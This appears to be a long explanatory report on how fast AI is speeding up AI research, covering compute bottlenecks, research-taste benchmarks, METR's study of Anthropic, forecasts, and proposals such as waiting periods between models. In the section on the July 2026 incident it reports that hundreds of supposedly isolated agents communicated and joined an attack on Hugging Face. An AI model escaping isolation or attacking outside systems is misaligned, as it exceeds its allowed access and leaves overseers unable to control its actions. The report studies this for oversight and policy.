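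When σ is exactly 1, returns have to exceed 1 divided by thinking's share of the work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts that share at 70%, based on labour's share of American research spending, so the threshold is about 1.4. If compute did half the work in a lab, the threshold would be 2. These thresholds don't apply to Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2, which already allows for the need to run experiments.

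Economists have not settled the question since. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI thinking can replace human thinking. It notes that experimental compute could still be a bottleneck, but leaves a full account of this possibility to later research.

### Choosing better experiments

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. AI researchers call this skill research taste, and *TastyBench* (2025) divides it into choosing which problem to work on and choosing how to approach it. If AIs have better taste than people, they can make more progress with the same chips and spend less time waiting for experiments to run.

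*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AIs decide how to tackle a research problem that someone else has chosen. It uses eight new problems in AI research, such as choosing pretraining data. The model under test describes experiments in words and interprets the results, while a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt is allowed 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU and 120 hours of real time. Only the hours when the GPU is busy count towards the 40, so the model can think between experiments without using them up.

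Twenty-four human experts attempted the same problems using the same coding agent, and models are compared with the best human attempt on each problem. A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs to reach it. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Because each attempt runs one experiment at a time on one GPU, a multiplier of 2 also halves the time spent waiting for experiments to run.

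| Measurement | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |
| Time for the best multiplier to double, 2023 to December 2025 | 14.0 months | 6.6 to 54 months |
| Time for the best multiplier to double since December 2025 | 3.0 months | 1.7 to 5.0 months |
| Time for the best final score, relative to the expert's, to double | 14.6 months | 8.4 to 29.8 months |

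In the 60/40 example, a multiplier of 2.3 would cut the 40 days of waiting to about 17 if all the waiting were for experiments of this kind. At ten times human speed, the cycle would then take 23 days instead of 46, and the highest possible speed-up would rise from 2.5 to 5.75. Better taste would therefore help this lab more than any further increase in thinking speed.

Models are rapidly getting quicker at reaching a score that an expert has already reached, as the multiplier shows, but the improvement in their final scores is not accelerating. An improvement loop has to go beyond the best existing methods, so the trend in final scores may be the better guide to its progress.

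Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether extra thinking can replace compute. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero. They found from transcripts that the model often predicted results and decided beforehand what would make it stop an experiment.

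Accurately predicting an experiment's result could save a lot of compute, because nobody would need to run the experiment. On 1,173 past experiments, the best models had closed about half the gap between a crude guess that repeats the previous score and the best prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

The tasks are much tidier than research at a leading lab, because each runs on a single GPU and has a fast, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 final solutions they classified contained a component new to the literature. The human experts' solutions didn't either, so the lack of novelty doesn't put the models at a disadvantage on these tasks,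 but such tasks can't show whether models would find a deeper idea when one was needed.

Models also seem weaker at judging which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, as judged by experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among researchers. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which succeeded, so the test measures agreement with experts rather than correctness.

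Better taste could still strengthen the feedback that Cunningham and colleagues judged too weak to sustain itself. On TasteVal, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently made experimental compute about 15% more productive, an effect they left out of their estimate. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that, if AI ran the whole lab, this effect would make progress self-sustaining under most of the assumptions Cunningham and colleagues consider. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would be self-sustaining under fewer of those assumptions, and under none once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The calculation assumes that gains on one GPU carry over to the leading labs, which nobody has tested.

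A researcher who always picked the right experiment would avoid every failed one, but would still have to train the final model. If that training run takes 54 days, each round of improvement takes at least 54 days until someone finds a faster way to train.

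## How much has AI already sped up AI research?

AI can take over much of a lab's work without speeding up progress by the same amount, because a lab can hand nearly all of its coding to AI and still wait 54 days for a training run. Reports of a speedup usually measure either the share of the work that AI does, the output of each researcher, or how fast a lab's models improve in calendar time.

If an AI takes over all of the coding, which used to fill half of each researcher's day, each researcher's output can double. But the lab has no more chips than before. In the formula Davidson uses, with equal weights on thinking and compute and a ρ of −1, doubling the thinking alone makes progress only a third faster.

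### How much of the work AI does

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its own software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. These figures measure only who wrote the code. Claude gets credit for every line of a change even if an engineer spent a day deciding what it should do and checking it.

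Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover the rest of the job by rating how large a part Claude plays in each AI research and development task. The share of work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the tasks, according to therandomarchivist's *2027*, a newsletter essay that collects such figures. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and human judges might have rated the same work differently.

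OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how long agents run. Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation together ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000.

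Running time measures labour, not how much research it produces. An agent that runs for eight hours and achieves nothing still adds a full workday to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August. Writing code was the largest in January, and the agents have since given much more technical help and done much more monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output. This measure would understate the agents' part in planning, because a plan takes far fewer words than a program. But OpenAI says people still set the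 research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### Where agents still need people

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Part of its evidence is that the agents' success rates on tasks researchers gave them generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

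In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam sees a flat trend in OpenAI's data on real research tasks. OpenAI excludes every task whose outcome was uncertain, so its success rates could rise even if agents made no progress on open-ended work, which is the hardest to score.

Kirgis and colleagues tested open-ended work directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge other answers to their own research questions harshly. Still, the results fit Toner and colleagues' distinction between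 research engineering and research science.

### How much more each researcher gets done

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold figure implies for research. He assumed that each line of code is as useful and concise as before, then applied several standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. In all of them, coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output.

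In a simple model, output is the square root of the product of code and other work, so the two matter equally. Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If coding has only a third of the weight, output rises by the cube root of 8, so it doubles.

The result depends heavily on the assumed quality of the new code. If half of it is padding, the useful code has risen only fourfold, and the first model's gain falls from 2.8 to 2. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

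Readers of Kwa's note also objected that when code takes little effort to write, a team can build and test ideas it would once have dropped, so it may write much more code without finding many more good ideas. One reader considered a case in which other work takes half of a researcher's time and every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, the amount of code could then at most double, provided none of it went to waste. An eightfold increase therefore means either that other work limits research less than this case assumes or that much of the new code contributes little.

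OpenAI tracks the number of experiments per active experimenter, which is a closer measure of research than lines of code. It reached its highest level in August 2026, in records that begin in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its supply of compute also grew a lot in that time, so the agents may explain only part of the increase. Researchers there also ask each other for technical help less often. Attendance fell at several teams' regular sessions for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

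### Why surveys give such large numbers

The highest estimates of output come from asking employees. Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would make Anthropic's AI tools as valuable to the company as having no AI help but having all its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

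By October 2026, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded them as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

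People are also bad at judging how much time AI saves them. In a note on its own survey of AI use, METR (2026) cites an average overestimate of 40 percentage points. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey as evidence that AI could not yet automate research, and METR's review of the report found this just as unconvincing. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

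Controlled trials avoid the problem of self-assessment, because they time the work. METR ran two with open-source software developers:

| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, developers from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

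Both of the later intervals include zero effect. METR still thinks AI probably sped up these developers by late 2025, and that the gain could be much larger for developers and tasks that weren't in the trial. If the people who benefit most from AI won't join an experiment that sometimes forbids it, the experiment will underestimate the benefit. The trials also predate the models the labs used in 2026, so they are better evidence about the reliability of surveys than about the current speed-up.

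### OpenAI's High rating for self-improvement

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI published the system card, or safety report, for GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI rated Astra, but not Sol, High for AI self-improvement, the first time it had given that rating to a model it released outside the company.

Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model counts as High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, Critical, requires either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a sustained increase in the pace of progress, with OpenAI making a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

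In one of the tests, each model had to rewrite and optimise the training process for a small language model, using short experiments on an H100 GPU. therandomarchivist reports that Astra cut the training time by an average of 42.87%, and that Sol cut it by 14.59% under comparable conditions. This means training was 1.75 times as fast with Astra's changes and 1.17 times as fast with Sol's.

The size of such a gain depends on how much the starting program can be improved, and much of the gain may not carry over to large models, as with the 31-fold speed-up in the NanoGPT speedrun. The test shows that Astra is much better than Sol at a useful kind of engineering, but it doesn't measure how much either model speeds up OpenAI's work as a whole.

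### METR's study of Anthropic

METR has published the most direct estimate of pace. About two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on training compute, staffing, AI usage and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free for the work.

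METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR describes this as roughly two years of past progress in one year (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Other choices of data and method give different answers:

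| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

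METR's main estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR calls three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

An acceleration is harder to see without the unreleased models. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 to 167 between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, which is slightly faster than the longer trend but much less than double.

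The two trends may differ because Anthropic was catching up. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's models used to lag on Epoch's index. A company that is catching up improves faster than the leaders, even if the leaders' pace never changes. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation, but METR offers two others. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

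The index also covers only well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check. METR warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues at METR similarly concluded that, in public models, the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

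### How METR estimated AI's share

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It based this guess on what else could have caused the change and whether AI's contribution looked large enough to explain it. METR couldn't measure AI's effect directly because Anthropic never stopped using AI for a few months to see how much its progress slowed.

It is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because Anthropic's compute kept growing no faster than before. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, though METR found them hard to interpret. It also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share has grown since.

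Todd had earlier listed four possible explanations for a jump in Anthropic's scores with Claude Mythos: chance, an unusually large increase in training compute, skills at multi-step tasks that build on one another, and AI's help with research. METR's study makes the first two less likely. Adding newer models to the data raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, but if a single model had scored high by chance, later scores should have returned to the old trend. The third is still possible. If models have learned general skills that make further skills easier to learn, scores could accelerate without AI helping with research.

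New training methods are another rival explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The first such models appeared in late 2024, during METR's baseline period, so their arrival alone wouldn't explain a further increase after October 2025. But people at Anthropic could have kept improving the method themselves.

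Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the most important part of the finding.

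METR reports two other facts that affect how much weight its judgement deserves. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. A member of METR's team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Even at Anthropic, AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. METR found that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data and compute, including compute for experiments. But its view of the possible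 bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data, and it says it is not confident in the conclusion.

### Does METR's estimate conflict with Anthropic's?

In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused a sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. This conclusion and METR's finding two months later can both be true, although they seem to conflict.

METR's factor of 1.9 includes every cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase over the old pace, or 0.72, then AI by itself would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double. METR's data also extend past September and include a model that finished training in September or October. Finally, Anthropic's conclusion was about sustained acceleration, and a lab can briefly double its pace without sustaining it.

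Assuming the same 80% share, AI's contribution ranges from 1.4 to 2.4 across METR's interval, so the data are too uncertain to show whether it has passed two.

METR wrote that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, thinks the findings show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

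McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but "it’s hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where the company stands relative to its policy.

### Progress per unit of AI thinking

All of these estimates of pace use calendar time. None measures how much progress an AI makes per unit of its own thinking, but some rough calculations are possible.

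At 1.9 times the old pace, a year's worth of earlier progress takes about 6.3 months. An agent that ran without a break and thought five times as fast as a person, the ratio that METR's task timings suggest for technical work, would go through about 2.6 years of subjective time in those 6.3 months. A human researcher in 2024 saw the same amount of progress in one year. Measured in its own time, the agent would see its field advance at about 40% of the pace that researcher saw.

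That compares today's AIs with people in the past. To find out whether progress is also accelerating in the AIs' subjective time, we would need to know how much faster they think now than before October 2025. If their speed hasn't changed, progress is 1.9 times as fast in their subjective time too. If they now think twice as fast, each subjective year contains almost as much progress as it did then. METR's estimate is consistent with either case because it doesn't measure the agents' speed.

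Counting the thinking of all the agents together gives a different result. Suppose a lab that once used no agents now runs 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, as OpenAI did in August. Its total labour per human workday has grown from 1 workday to 4.1. If its progress has doubled, each workday of labour now produces about half as much progress as before. If the agents also do five human workdays' worth of thinking in each agent-workday, the total is 16.5 workdays, and progress per unit of thinking has fallen by almost 90%.

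These figures combine OpenAI's running time with a doubling that METR estimated for Anthropic, so they only illustrate how the calculation works. They also treat every hour of agent time as useful thinking, although agents spend some of it waiting for programs or repeating failed attempts. But some fall is likely, because agents do the parts of research that are easiest to hand over, duplicate one another's work, and compete for the same chips.

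If progress per unit of thinking is falling, today's acceleration depends on labs running more and more AI labour, and it could slow once they can't increase that labour quickly enough, unless better models reverse the fall. METR's data at Anthropic included spending on agents over time. Someone with access could make a first estimate of progress per unit of AI thinking by adjusting that spending for changes in the price of running a model and comparing it with the gains on the index in the same months.

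## How much time would people have to respond, and what could give them more?

People read, argue and vote at the same speed however fast AI systems think, so people's ability to respond to a new system depends mainly on how much calendar time they have. An AI's subjective time matters when it competes or bargains with people, because it can do a lot of thinking between their moves.

### When each kind of time matters

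Laws, audits and safety research by people all take physical time, so the relevant measure of progress for this work is how much AI improves per calendar month. Suppose auditors need 90 days to examine a model. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 16 points a year, so it would rise about four points during the audit. If progress were twice as fast, it would rise about eight points, and the audit would be twice as out of date when it was published.

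The podcast host Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that if each round of improvement is shorter than the last, people have less and less time to check that a new model is safe before it helps to build the next one.

In a contest with people, an AI's subjective thinking time is the physical time between human moves multiplied by its speed ratio. At 50 times human speed, a 90-day review gives the AI about 12 subjective years. If a company changes its passwords every 30 days, an AI attacker at that speed has about four subjective years to find a way in with each set. A diplomat who takes a weekend to consider an offer gives the AI on the other side 100 subjective days to prepare its next one.

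These figures assume that the AI runs the whole time and works on nothing else. If reviewers switch a model on only for their tests, it does almost no thinking in the 90 days. People can therefore take away an AI's speed advantage while they control every copy, but they can't switch off a copy that someone has stolen.

### Nine days to trace an attack

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in July 2026 when many of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Fortune's coverage give these dates:

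- **11 to 13 July:** The agents attack Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them.

OpenAI traced the attack nine days after it started and seven days after it ended. In those nine days, an agent thinking five times as fast as a person could do 45 days of thinking at human speed. If all 700 agents ran for the full three days of the attack, their combined running time was almost six years.

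OpenAI was investigating its own agents and could search its own records, an advantage most investigators won't have. An outside agency would probably have taken longer. We can't predict from one incident how long the next will take. OpenAI now knows what to look for, but more capable agents may be better at hiding.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't show how he reached that estimate. If he is even roughly right, a nine-day delay would cost far more next time.

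### How long laws take

Amodei (2026) complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI can change completely in that time. Recent laws on advanced AI have taken between one year and more than three to go from proposal to taking effect. The table converts those times, and the times for two shorter responses, into how much thinking one AI could do meanwhile. It uses a speed ratio of 5, roughly what METR's task timings suggest for today's agents, and a hypothetical ratio of 50.

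| Response | Physical time | AI's thinking time at 5 times human speed | At 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI traces the July attack | 9 days | 45 days | 1.2 years |
| A 90-day review | 90 days | 1.2 years | 12 years |
| California's SB 53 (January 2025 to January 2026) | 1 year | 5 years | 50 years |
| New York's RAISE Act (March 2025 to January 2027) | 22 months | 9 years | 92 years |
| EU AI Act (April 2021 to August 2024) | 39 months | 16 years | 163 years |

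The column of physical times matters most for lawmakers. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimates, 22 months would bring about as much progress as three and a half years did at the earlier pace.

A law can also be in force long before its main duties apply. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review, so the first of them will apply more than six and a half years after the Act was proposed. The law that postponed them took only about eight months, so legislatures can move faster.

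Companies can respond sooner than legislatures if they decide in advance what will trigger a response. For example, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development and make its models harder to steal by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. A few days before METR published its study, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" reach this point. A trigger saves time only if someone notices when the company reaches it, and METR thought the acceleration was already greater in August than Anthropic had suggested in its risk report.

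### How soon forecasters expect automated research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has one of the shortest timelines among detailed forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's study, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. "Superhuman" here means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

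They reached these dates in several ways:

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of Anthropic's research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

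The dates agree fairly well, but the methods aren't independent, because most depend on METR's study or Anthropic's reports about itself. The February date is the weakest. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The group kept only the simulated futures in which this happened, so the date relies on an unlikely part of a model that had just predicted poorly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error and say they reached no strong conclusions. The model gave later dates when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 times in May.

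A single study can move a forecast by about three years. Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people have read too much into METR's study. He gives three main reasons:

- Anthropic may have sharply increased its compute for experiments. If that compute grew at twice its usual rate, he calculates, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.
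- A sevenfold gain in each researcher's speed could explain METR's figure, but would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was 40%. Tadepalli says this implies a gain of only about 1.3 times.
- Faster AI research doesn't show that an AI researcher would soon be able to do everything else. Progress in other fields may depend on data that takes time to collect.

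Tadepalli's second reason is weaker than it looks. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use current models instead of GPT-5.2, so their answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 had already contributed. His third reason matters most for how much time people would have to respond. If he is right, they could have months or years between the first superhuman AI researcher and an AI that surpasses experts in every field.

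Evidence from work inside the labs also gives some support to slower forecasts. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real work tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted.

Expert panels give far later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050. The institute's definition is demanding, since the AI must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The survey also predates METR's study, and the institute says the median expert seems to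 be substantially underestimating progress.

Different definitions can't explain the whole gap between 2027 and 2050, because AI that can automate all white-collar work would nearly meet the panel's definition. Even people who fear extreme risks from AI mostly expect them in a few years, not a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

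When Lifland and colleagues published, July 2027 was eight months away, which is less time than California needed for its law. If the panel's median date is right, a legislature would have time to pass such a law, see it fail and replace it several times. thezvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it fails when the arrival comes later.

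### Measuring the pace

Ord lists several ways to restrict self-improvement, including a limit on how much capability may rise per month, mandatory pauses when AI reaches certain levels, and bans on some methods. A monthly limit would directly slow capability growth, which is what matters most to auditors and lawmakers. On the Epoch index, a limit of 1.2 points a month would hold progress to about its average rate since September 2024.

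But a lab that trains a new model every six months might gain nothing for five months and then seven points at once, so the limit would have to apply to an average. A jump of seven points also gives people less chance to learn from mistakes than seven small steps would. Ord considers such jumps dangerous in themselves, because society would have no experience with systems of intermediate power. Limiting the size of each step would help.

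Ord's work on generation time suggests a simpler kind of report, in which labs state when each round of improvement started and finished and what it changed. These reports wouldn't slow improvement, but if rounds were getting shorter, auditors would know in advance that they will have less time for each model. An inspector could check the dates against records from the lab's computers. A limit on capability is much harder to verify, because a model's score depends on which tests the inspector uses, and a lab can train its models to do well or badly on them.

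OpenAI has suggested measuring the pace by perplexity, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about the next token. At a perplexity of 8, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Inspectors could measure it on text the lab has never seen. But perplexity mostly reflects pretraining, and a lab can improve a system in other ways. AIDE², for example, improved an agent without changing its model's weights, so the model's perplexity stayed the same.

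Outsiders currently have very little information about AI's role in AI research. Sarma and colleagues at RAND point out that nobody systematically reports how much of the research is automated, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how many improvements come from AI's ideas. Toner and colleagues add that early transparency laws don't focus on these indicators. The think tank IFP recommends that companies publish this information and that Congress require them to report incidents and protect whistleblowers. It also wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. These measures might help people notice a dangerous change months earlier, though they wouldn't slow development.

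### A waiting period for new models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*), and a government agency could extend the wait (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days, though it lets new models do safety research during that time.

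A fixed wait affects a fast loop much more than a slow one. The table shows how many rounds of improvement would fit into a year if all progress stopped during each wait.

| Length of a round without the wait | Rounds per year, no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 54 days | 6.8 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 3.8 |

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away. The comparison fits the number of rounds, because a 90-day wait would limit each lab to four rounds a year. By Ord's theorem, a minimum length for each round also rules out a singularity. But the wait would not limit how much a model improves in each round.

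It would also slow progress less than the table suggests, because the previous model can continue the research. Since the rule covers only newly trained models, an agent could still rewrite its own scaffold every two hours. That gap may not matter much if Ord is right that gains from the scaffold alone soon run out.

An inspector could check the wait by comparing the date a training run ended with the date the model got its first research job. A lab could evade the rule by using an unfinished version of the model, or by describing work on capabilities as safety work. To catch this, the inspector would also need to check what the model was doing.

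Amodei's other proposals would slow a lab only when it failed a test. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, companies would have to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, and outside testers could block any model they found too dangerous. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that skilled engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable.

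A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. The ban wouldn't slow the development of AI below the threshold for superintelligence, and inspectors would need a way to predict which training runs would cross it.

### The pauses so far

OpenAI and Anthropic have both voluntarily paused some of their work. Axios, the Associated Press, Reuters and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describe OpenAI's pauses, and Amodei announced Anthropic's.

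| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, as it announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools | From late September, until it had more safeguards |
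| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse |

Pausing a release protects the public from misuse, but the lab can still use the model in its own research. If it does, the gap between what the lab has and what outsiders have seen grows, and outsiders get less warning. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so even shelving a release didn't hold back its public models for long.

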